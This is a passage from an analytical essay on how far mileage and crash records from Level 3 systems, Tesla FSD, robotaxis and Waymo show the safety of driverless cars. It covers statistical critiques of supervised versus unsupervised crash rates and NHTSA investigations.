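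Mercedes-Benz offered the highest speed with Drive Pilot, at 95 km/h, but the company clarified to Carscoops that this was available only in Germany and that the American version was still limited to 60 km/h. Drive Pilot reached American customers in late 2023. In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that it had been temporarily withdrawn. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that it was working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph) and on a driverless Level 4 system.

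BMW's product worked in even fewer conditions. BMWBlog reported that it did not work in construction zones, in rain, or in wintry conditions below 3°C. According to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026), BMW decided to drop the system because it had few uses and was expensive.

The narrow conditions also limited the evidence. Suppose 10,000 owners each used a traffic-jam system for 50 hours a year at an average of 30 km/h. Together they would drive 15 million km a year. Human drivers on German motorways have one fatal accident per 662 million km on average, so the fleet would need 44 years to drive that far. All of that driving would be in slow traffic and good weather, so it would provide little evidence about safety at 130 km/h in rain.

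Audi never released its Level 3 system, and Honda stopped at 100 leased cars. Mercedes-Benz and BMW withdrew theirs for commercial reasons, so the stage meant to support the next one ended early. None of these products failed because of a known series of crashes at Level 3. A release plan therefore needs each stage to be both safe and affordable for long enough to produce the evidence for the next.

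### China's Level 3 permits

China gathers evidence separately from private sales. On 15 December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved two electric cars for Level 3 driving on named roads. According to China Daily's *China grants first ever L3 autonomous driving approvals*, Changan's car may drive itself in traffic jams in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and BAIC's Arcfox model may do so on designated expressways in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. Both must stay in a single lane.

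The approvals also restrict what the driver may do. In the BAIC car, according to People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, the driver may look away briefly but may not close their eyes for long, leave the seat or unfasten the seat belt. If the system detects a violation, it prompts the driver to take over. A Changan manager said in People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩* that private customers could not yet buy the cars but could book a ride through an app. Changan's car has backups for functions such as braking and steering, so that a single fault does not leave it without control.

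TechInsights (2026) describes the Chinese programme as state-enabled validation to support Level 4, rather than a commercial launch. Its advantage over the German products is that it does not depend on private buyers paying for a system that works on only a few roads. The selected operators can also return detailed records. But if they are more attentive than ordinary drivers, their results will make the handover to private customers look easier than it is.

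Just Auto's *Changan hails L3 autonomous driving approval in China* reports Changan's claims that it tested 185 categories of scenario, that extreme conditions made up 36% of testing, and that its cars met a complex risk every 38.9 km. The testing seems demanding, but readers cannot calculate an accident rate from these figures without the total distance and the number of failures.

*L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中 从“个案破冰”到“体系验证* (2026) reported that in October 2026 a ministry official said a second round of approvals was under way and promised closer monitoring of vehicles in operation. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reported in December that BYD had deployed several cars for road tests. The permit covers only testing, so it does not yet allow BYD's customers to use Level 3 driving on motorways at 120 km/h. China is preparing the faster stage while it is still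 gathering experience with the approved cars at 50 and 80 km/h.

### Mobileye's ladder and Google's choice

Mobileye's product range stages automation by level. Its SuperVision system steers with the driver's hands off the wheel but eyes on the road. Chauffeur lets the driver look away in certain conditions, and Drive is for vehicles with no driver. The products share a camera system, so Mobileye can find that system's errors in cars with SuperVision before relying on it in a driverless car. Chauffeur and Drive add a second system, based on radar and lidar, which is meant to perceive the road independently of the cameras.

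Mobileye argues that this independence greatly reduces the testing needed. If each system made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of the cameras' errors coincided with an error of the other system, perhaps because both had trouble with the same unusual object, both would fail together once in a million hours. SuperVision's record does not show how often the errors coincide, because it includes no driving with the second system.

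Google decided not to sell a supervised product. In 2012 it let employees from outside its self-driving project commute on freeways in cars that steered and braked while they supervised. The volunteers had promised to watch the road, and cameras in the cars recorded them. Google later reported that they soon trusted the system too much. One turned round to search the back seat at 65 mph. In 2017 Waymo, the project's successor, showed footage of drivers napping and putting on make-up.

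Google concluded that better automation made supervision worse, and that a person who had stopped following the traffic could not take over safely at short notice. This is an objection to assuming that each SAE level is safer than the one below it. A Level 2 system that rarely makes mistakes may be more dangerous than a less reliable one whose driver stays alert.

Chris Urmson, who then led the project, also doubted that steady improvement would turn driver assistance into self-driving. In a 2015 talk he compared the idea to learning to fly by practising jumps. Learned driving functions have since made the technical gap between the two look smaller, because one network can serve both supervised and driverless cars, but the problem of inattentive drivers remains.

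The experiment involved a small group of Google employees and did not measure a crash rate, so it cannot show that supervised systems do more harm than good. Google also continued to release automation in stages. Waymo kept trained safety drivers in its test cars, opened a driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and later expanded to denser cities and to freeways. Waymo avoided asking customers to supervise, but with each expansion it still had to show that its earlier mileage was relevant to the new roads.

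### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, started in San Francisco, a hard place to drive. Its founder, Kyle Vogt, wrote in 2017 that a minute of testing there was about as valuable as an hour in the suburbs. The company staged its service by time and area within the city. In June 2022 it began charging for driverless rides at night, in part of the city and at no more than 30 mph.

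On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night. City officials had objected that robotaxis were obstructing fire engines. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues a separate permit, asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

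On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still struck her. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over. Pulling over is a sensible response to many crashes, but here it dragged her about 20 feet and made her injuries worse.

The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It called the cars unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, including by not initially showing officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this at first, but in 2024 it admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. An authority that grants or withdraws stages based on evidence needs a way to get that evidence without relying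 on the company's account.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and estimated in its recall filing that, before the software fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles by then. Under the Poisson model, a fleet has only a 5% to 39% chance of having such a crash over that distance, so it would most likely not have happened during the earlier stages. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would have had 5 to 50 such crashes a year. The small fleet limited the harm but could not prevent the first injury.

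Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States within days of the suspension. It later resumed some driving with humans at the wheel, but never reopened its driverless service. In December 2024 General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business and moved the work to driver assistance for private cars.

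## What supervised miles say about driving without supervision

Tesla built most of its record in customers' cars, with the owner supervising. That record is evidence that driverless cars are safe only if the low number of crashes is not due to the human supervisor, which is the fourth premise of the argument from mileage.

### The human share of a crash rate

Call an error by the system dangerous if it would cause a crash unless somebody stepped in. A crash in a supervised car then requires both a dangerous error and a driver who fails to correct it in time:

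crashes per mile = e × m

Here e is the number of dangerous errors per mile, and m is the share of them that the driver misses. A mileage record measures only the product. One crash per 6 million miles, which is close to Tesla's latest figure, fits both of these invented cars:

| | Error-prone car | Reliable car |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between dangerous errors | 6,000 miles | 600,000 miles |
| Errors the driver catches | 999 in 1,000 | 9 in 10 |
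| Distance between crashes with a supervising driver | 6 million miles | 6 million miles |
| Distance between crashes with nobody supervising | 6,000 miles | 600,000 miles |
| Dangerous errors an owner meets at 12,000 miles a year | 2 a year | 1 in 50 years |

Without supervision, the error-prone car would crash a hundred times as often as the reliable one. An assessor cannot distinguish the two by collecting more supervised miles, because those miles only make the estimate of the product of e and m more precise. The assessor needs separate evidence about e or m.

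The formula leaves out crashes that nobody in the car can prevent, such as being hit from behind at a red light, and those that drivers occasionally cause by taking over. Drivers also miss some kinds of error far more often than others. Low sun can blind the driver as well as the cameras, so m is probably high for errors in glare and low for a slow drift out of the lane in good light. If each kind of error has its own e and m, the crash rate is the sum of e times m over all kinds. Errors that drivers catch easily rarely appear in a supervised crash record, but they would also cause crashes in a driverless car.

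### Why better automation can weaken supervision

Suppose engineers improve the error-prone car tenfold, to one dangerous error every 60,000 miles. If its drivers still catch 999 errors in 1,000, it crashes once every 60 million miles. If they relax and catch 99 in 100, it crashes once every 6 million miles, as often as before the improvement. If they catch only 95 in 100, it crashes once every 1.2 million miles, five times as often as before. An owner would now meet a dangerous error about once in five years, and so would get very little practice at catching them.

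Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. The system failed far more often than a modern car does, so these rates do not apply to driving, but the results suggest that people watch a machine more closely when they have reason to distrust it.

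Victor, Tivesten and colleagues at Volvo Cars (2018) came closer to real driving in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. They put 76 drivers on a test track in a car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly. After about half an hour, the car failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane. Twenty-one drivers (28%) crashed even though they had seen the obstacle. Many apparently expected the car to deal with it. A camera that checks where drivers are looking would not have prevented these crashes.

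Road studies of driver supervision have had mixed results. Reagan and colleagues (2021), at the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that drivers of a Volvo with lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention after a month as at the start. Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, examined more than 8,000 difficult situations in which drivers took back control from Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, and found none in which the driver had failed to respond properly.

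By the zero-failure bound, that result would put m below about one in 2,700. But the researchers started from moments when a driver took over, so their sample was unlikely to include errors that nobody noticed. Autopilot also needed help every few miles at the time, so its drivers had constant practice. So the low m on the road is compatible with the high m on the test track.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

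On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A paid operator was behind the wheel to catch the driving system's errors.

The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away, but classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay at that point to avoid braking for false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked up about a second before the impact and braked after it.

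The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash. They named the operator's distraction as the main cause, but also blamed Uber for doing too little to keep operators attentive. The company had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months earlier.

The New York Times reported that month that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions, so the operator had not been lulled by near-perfect software. Evidently, even frequent errors, pay and training do not guarantee attention. One crash is not enough to estimate m, but this one shows how much can depend on m, because Uber had left its operator as the only effective protection against this error.

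### Counting disengagements

Disengagements seem to offer a way to measure e. If every dangerous error leads to either a crash or a rescue by the driver, the maker can count the errors by adding crashes and rescues. Over the 9.48 billion miles in Tesla's latest report, the error-prone car would have needed about 1.6 million rescues and the reliable car about 14,000, so even a rough count would distinguish them.

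It is hard to tell which disengagements were rescues, because drivers also take over to change the route, to let somebody merge, or because they are late. Nervous drivers take over long before the system has had a chance to react, which raises the count without showing any error. Inattentive drivers lower the count, because an error they miss leads to no disengagement if it causes no harm.

A maker can simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* for about 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with trained drivers on board. Waymo's cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, many of them minor, and the simulations predicted another 29 without takeovers. On that estimate, the drivers prevented about 60% of the contacts. The result depends on how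 the simulated road users behave, but it directly estimates the drivers' contribution to safety.

Tesla could apply the same method to its customers' takeovers, which would be more useful than billions more supervised miles. Its public safety figures include collisions but not the number of necessary takeovers, which is also missing from its 25-fold claim for version 15.

### Tesla's safety report

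Tesla updates its figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, every quarter to cover the previous twelve months. Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports the October 2026 figures for North America, which were 1,579 major collisions in 9.48 billion miles.

Tesla counts an impact as a collision if it sets off an airbag or changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. It classes a collision as major if an airbag or another restraint deploys. Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any time in the preceding five seconds, even if the driver had taken over before the impact. The count includes collisions that were somebody else's fault.

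| North America, twelve months to autumn 2026 | Miles per major collision | Miles per minor collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | 6,006,200 | 1,760,823 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 685,390 |
| Tesla driven manually, built before 2014 without them | 845,915 | 285,435 (estimate) |
| Average US vehicle | 660,164 (estimate) | 225,322 (estimate) |

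The active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. Tesla bases its headline claim of nine times fewer major collisions than the US average on these figures. The margin of error from 1,579 collisions is only about 5%, so chance explains little of the difference.

Customers had driven a total of 16.7 billion miles with FSD by October. According to Electrek (2026), Elon Musk said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would need about 10 billion miles of data, after earlier saying 6 billion. The fleet has passed both figures, but Tesla still requires customers to supervise. Musk was talking about training data, and neither figure came with a calculation linking it to a crash rate.

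The rate has improved. In the November 2025 edition, Tesla reported 715 major collisions, or one per 5.1 million miles (Tesla North, *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims*, 2025). Chance alone can't explain the difference of about 18%.

In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous critic Motorhead (2026) uses NHTSA's crash reports to argue that FSD is getting worse. Crashes in which a Tesla had driver assistance on and its airbags deployed rose to 950 in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. But the mileage in Tesla's reports grew about 2.6-fold between the two editions, and the share driven away from highways rose from 36% to 42%. The  crash and mileage periods do not match exactly, but these numbers fit a roughly constant crash rate better than a sharp decline in safety.

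### Objections to the comparison

The ninefold advantage over the average US vehicle is the weakest part of the report. Koopman (2025) points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that every new car has. Tesla's own table supports him, since Teslas driven manually go three times as far between major collisions as the average vehicle. A factor of three in the ninefold gap is therefore present without FSD.

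The two sides of that comparison also count different events. For the US average, Tesla divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes that left at least one passenger vehicle needing a tow. Many of those vehicles had no airbag deployment, and Tesla would not count one of its own cars in the same situation as having had a major collision. Tesla estimates the US figure for minor collisions from the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars.

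Reuters made a stronger accusation in May 2026. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, Reuters found that Tesla had arrived at "10 times safer" by comparing its airbag crashes with all American crashes, including fender benders. The method on Tesla's safety page uses tow-away crashes, so the mismatch is smaller, though it still favours FSD.

Tesla concedes that its US estimate may be too high or too low, partly because many crashes are never reported to the police. It says the most direct and valid comparison is with manually driven Teslas, because both groups come from the same fleet and are measured with the same equipment. This comparison answers the objection about vehicle age well, and it reduces the claimed advantage from ninefold to threefold.

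That threefold advantage depends on where people use FSD. Suppose FSD and human drivers were equally safe on every road, with one major collision per 5 million miles on highways and one per 1.5 million elsewhere. If 58% of FSD miles and 30% of manual miles were on highways, FSD would still average a third more miles between major collisions. Koopman compared highway driving alone, using the November 2025 figures, and found a 1.8-fold advantage. He considers even that number unsound, because Tesla does not say precisely which roads it counts as highways.

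Tesla has answered with a finer breakdown. *Article 39*, part of its European evidence, compares FSD with manually driven Teslas by class of road and reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD, an advantage of 1.7 to 3.2 times. If the classes are narrow enough, road mix cannot explain all of the difference.

The figures from Australia and New Zealand also show fewer collisions with FSD, but the gap is smaller. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* (2026) reports 40% fewer collisions of any kind over 160 million km. That distance implies about 90 collisions, so the reduction could be anywhere from roughly 26% to 51%.

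Even on the same road, FSD miles may be easier than manual ones. Koopman mentions reports that FSD switches off in sun glare, and drivers tend to take over before a construction zone or a confusing junction. Both shift hard miles from the FSD record to the manual one, which makes FSD look better and human driving look worse. The drivers may also differ. In late 2025, Koopman divided FSD's total mileage by the number of equipped cars and got about 2,200 miles per car. A minority of owners, or a minority of trips, must therefore account for much of the record, and nobody outside Tesla knows how safely those owners drive without FSD. Tesla could largely settle this by comparing the same owners' driving with and without FSD, on the same roads and in similar conditions.

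Koopman criticises the five-second rule because NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was active. At 65 mph a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds, and a surprised driver may struggle for longer. But a 30-second window would also include crashes that had nothing to do with FSD. Publishing the counts for both windows would be fairest.

The record is probably least complete for the worst crashes. A severe impact can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, and Koopman says he knows of several fatal crashes from which Tesla reported receiving no data. Tesla does not publish deaths as a separate category. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counted 236 crashes with Tesla driver assistance in NHTSA's data for July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added cases in November.

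These counts allow only a rough calculation. Electrek reported that customers drove about 29 million miles a day with FSD in late April. If they drove at the same rate in July, the four fatal crashes that month occurred over about 900 million miles, or one per 225 million miles, compared with a national average of one per 91 million. But with only four crashes, the 95% range runs from about one per 88 million miles to one per 820 million, so the true rate could be anywhere from about the national average to one-ninth of it. The crash count also includes crashes on Autopilot, but the mileage excludes Autopilot miles.

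Outsiders can't check most of this, because Tesla asks NHTSA to redact details of its crash reports. Koopman wrote in 2025 that no other company redacts as much. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated Tesla's safety claims or requested the underlying data. Koopman concludes that a fair comparison might show FSD to be either safer or more dangerous than manual driving. The later breakdown by road class makes it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, but it comes from the same unaudited data.

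### From a supervised rate to a driverless one

Even if the threefold advantage Tesla claims is real, it is the advantage of a person supervising FSD over a person driving alone, and neither group includes a driverless car.

Let m be the share of dangerous errors, those that would cause a major collision if not caught, that Tesla's customers miss. At one major collision per 6 million supervised miles, the formula from the beginning gives one dangerous error every 6 million × m miles. For a driverless version to match the 2.03 million miles between major collisions in a manually driven Tesla, m would have to be about 34%. If customers miss only 1%, a driverless version would have a major collision every 60,000 miles, about eleven times as often as the average US vehicle.

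This assumes that system errors cause all collisions. If half of them were beyond anyone's control, m would have to be about 20% for a driverless car to match a manually driven Tesla. A supervised record supports driverless operation only if the supervision was fairly poor. Tesla tells customers to watch the road at all times and monitors them with a cabin camera. The better this supervision works, the less Tesla's crash rate shows about what FSD could do alone.

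### NHTSA's investigations of FSD

Two large NHTSA investigations concern errors that drivers failed to correct. The agency opened the one on poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 cars, according to EcoloAuto's *L'enquête de la NHTSA sur le FSD de Tesla* (2026). By then it had linked nine crashes to the problem and planned to examine six more incidents.

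FSD is supposed to detect when its cameras cannot see well enough and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it gave an alert only immediately before impact or not at all. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare and fog also impair the supervising driver's vision, so supervision is probably weakest where the cameras fail.

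Tesla changed the detection software after the pedestrian's death. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the change would have affected about a third of the nine crashes. NHTSA was not convinced that updates had fixed the problem. It also suspects that limits in Tesla's data led the company to report too few such crashes. Those limits could also affect the safety report if Tesla relies on the same data for it.

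On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-point request, with answers due by 12 August. It asked for everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", because Tesla had removed radar from its cars in 2021 and has relied on cameras since. Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* rightly warns that the document's title proves nothing while its contents remain secret. The agency also asked why Tesla had changed its visibility alert from red to yellow and removed the sound. A quieter alert annoys drivers less but may raise m. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

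NHTSA opened the other investigation, into traffic violations, on 9 October 2025. It covered about 2.88 million cars and followed reports that Teslas on FSD had run red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. The agency began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes, and said it would examine whether drivers had enough warning and time to react. Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) still described the cars as under investigation in September 2026. NHTSA opened the case as a preliminary evaluation, the stage before an engineering analysis, so it started further from a possible recall than the visibility case is now.

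Neither investigation measures how often these errors happen per mile, so neither contradicts Tesla's average. But they identify errors that a driverless car would have to handle without help, including errors at red lights, which are a routine part of driving.

### Tesla's driverless taxis

Tesla's Robotaxi service provides more direct evidence because some of its miles were driven with nobody supervising from inside the car. Tesla launched the service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor. In about the first eight months, Tesla reported 14 crashes to NHTSA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

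Fortune (2026) estimated that Tesla's robotaxis had driven 800,000 miles, or 57,000 miles per crash, and concluded that they crashed four to eight times as often as human drivers. That comparison is too harsh because robotaxi operators must report many small contacts that human drivers would never report to the police, such as the two clipped mirrors mentioned in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Tesla cites an NHTSA estimate that the police never learn of 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. Correcting for this brings the human figure to roughly one crash per 240,000 miles. The human figure also counts crashes rather than the vehicles in them, and many crashes involve two vehicles. The robotaxis may still have done worse than human drivers, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

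Most of those miles had a monitor in the car. Tesla counts its driverless miles from 22 January 2026, and the total grew very quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Driverless miles since 22 January |
|---|---|
| July, second-quarter results | 380,000 |
| 3 September | 1 million |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million |
| 18 October | 3.1 million |

Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported that Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" with the July figure. A car with the average US rate of major collisions would have a 56% chance of having none over 380,000 miles, so the claim was no evidence that Tesla's cars were safer than average.

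The October total is more informative. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) gives Tesla's estimates of how many collisions human drivers would have caused over the same 3.1 million miles. The Poisson model turns each estimate into the chance that a fleet no better than those drivers would have had none:

| Outcome | Robotaxis | Tesla's estimate for human drivers | Chance of zero at the human rate |
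|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with injuries | 0 | 9.1 | 0.01% |
| Collisions with airbag deployment | 0 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| Collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 0.52 | 59% |

If Tesla's estimates are right, the absence of crashes with airbag deployments is fairly good evidence that the robotaxis have fewer of them than human drivers. The same record contains almost no information about pedestrians and cyclists, and even less about deaths, since human drivers causing deaths at the national rate would have had a 96% chance of causing none over this distance.

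The table's count of zero injuries needs caution because Tesla includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It excludes a crash in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign, and the SUV's occupant went to hospital. That seems fair for a count of harm the robotaxi caused, but the comparison holds only if the human estimate follows the same rule.

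The driving has also been relatively easy. About 68% of the miles come from Austin. The cars mainly use slow routes and mostly avoid highways and the more complex parts of cities, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026). They drove more than a third of the distance in the last 18 days of the period, so rare local problems have had little time to appear. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where a safety driver is still on board, Tesla does not count the miles as driverless.

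Humans can still help operate a car that counts as driverless. Most robotaxi companies let remote staff advise the software, but Tesla also lets its remote staff drive. Engadget describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was steering, one into a metal fence and one into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor on board. Tesla says it includes collisions under remote control in its driverless figures. It does not say how often remote operators prevent collisions, so even the driverless collision rate may partly reflect human intervention, to an unknown degree.

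Speeding may be a problem that collision counts do not show. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened a file on a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of driving too fast in active school zones. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency had counted four incidents, none with a crash or injury, and estimated the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA must decide by about 21 January 2027 whether to open an investigation. Three million miles without hitting a pedestrian does not refute the complaint, because a human driver would probably not have hit one over that distance either.

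Tesla expects to let customers' cars drive without supervision in the second quarter of 2027. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said on the company's third-quarter earnings call that owners would at first be able to add their cars to the Tesla-controlled Robotaxi network, and only within its zones. The robotaxis' driverless miles would be relevant to that step if the software and hardware are the same and the zones do not change much. For driverless trips elsewhere, Tesla would still depend mainly on its supervised record.

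## What the largest driverless fleet's record shows

Waymo's record avoids the main problem with Tesla's because no human sat in the car ready to correct its errors. It also covers far more than the 3.1 million driverless miles Tesla had reported by October 2026. On its Safety Impact Data Hub, Waymo compares its crash rates over 271.3 million driverless miles, through June 2026, with human crash rates in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed.

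Waymo's cars can request advice from remote staff, so the record measures the performance of the cars and staff together. This is a smaller problem than a supervising driver would be, because the commercial service also uses remote staff.

### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of every operator. It includes crashes regardless of fault and sorts them by the worst injury to anyone involved. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles. The comparison therefore omits a robotaxi that stops abruptly and causes two other cars to collide. It also omits human drivers who do this, so the data can't show whether robotaxis do it more often.

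The human baseline takes four steps:

1. Waymo collects police-reported crashes and total mileage for the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, because it still has too few freeway miles for a comparison.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one. A company's record includes every crash of every car in its fleet, so a baseline of 1.9 would make an average fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.
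3. It adjusts for the streets its cars use.
4. It raises the human rate of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them never reach the police. Dividing by 0.68 increases the rate by 47%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

For the third step, which Waymo (2025) introduced in March 2025, the company divides each area into small map cells. If hᵢ is the human crash rate in cell i and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles in that cell, the baseline is:

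baseline = Σ wᵢ × hᵢ

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles downtown. Their average is 3, but the human baseline for a robotaxi fleet that drives three quarters of its miles downtown would be 5.

The adjustment can't account for the time of day, because the human mileage for each cell is an annual average. This probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo than it should be. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Waymo says its fleet drives about four times the average driver's share of overnight miles, when crashes are more frequent.

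### Results by city and crash type

Waymo calculates confidence intervals for its crash rates with the exact Poisson method. The ranges below were calculated the same way from the crash counts implied by Waymo's published miles and percentages, and they assume the human crash rate is known exactly.

| Area | Driverless miles | Injury crashes, Waymo / expected | Reduction (95% range) | Serious or fatal crashes, Waymo / expected |
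|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 52 / 180 | 71% (62–78%) | 1 / 9.5 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 million | 55 / 553 | 90% (87–93%) | 2 / 32.6 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 58 / 167 | 65% (55–74%) | 0 / 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 11 / 68 | 84% (71–92%) | 0 / 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 7 / 56 | 87% (74–95%) | 0 / 1.9 |
| All | 271.3 million | 183 / 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) | 3 / 58 |

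In every area, the reduction in injury crashes is far too large to be luck, but its size depends heavily on the human baseline. Waymo's rate is similar in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The human baseline is 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, which is why the reduction is larger in San Francisco.

The data also show which kinds of injury crash have become rarer:

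| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% (94–98%) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% (36–58%) |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% (84–97%) |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% (90% to over 99%) |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% (69–91%) |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% (74–94%) |
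| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% (37–73%) |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% (63–92%) |

Front-to-rear crashes fell the least and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A carefully driven car can avoid hitting others more easily than it can keep others from hitting it. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, published in *Understanding AI*, reviewed 78 of Waymo's injury and airbag crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

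### The three serious crashes

Waymo's headline figure of 95% fewer serious crashes is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than expected, a reduction of 94.82%, which implies 58 expected crashes (55 ÷ 0.9482) and three actual ones. By the Poisson method, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over this distance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

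The same calculation gives three serious crashes in each of the last three editions. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes than human drivers would have had through December 2025, a difference of 35, and Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer through March, a difference of 47. The fleet drove about 100 million more miles between December and June. Human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes over that distance, but Waymo's count did not rise.

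Part of the reason may be delay, because Waymo adds a crash to this category only after it obtains a police report that records a death or an incapacitating injury. Until then, it lists the crash as "unknown". Waymo's percentages imply one serious crash in the Phoenix area, but at least two crashes there may qualify. One killed a motorcyclist in Tempe in September 2025. In the other, in Scottsdale in June 2026, a speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo car and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. The police may have rated the SUV driver's injuries as less than incapacitating, or Waymo may not have received their report yet.

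One or two missing cases would not change the conclusion. Even if Waymo later had to add five crashes, it would have eight against 58, still 86% fewer.

### Deaths

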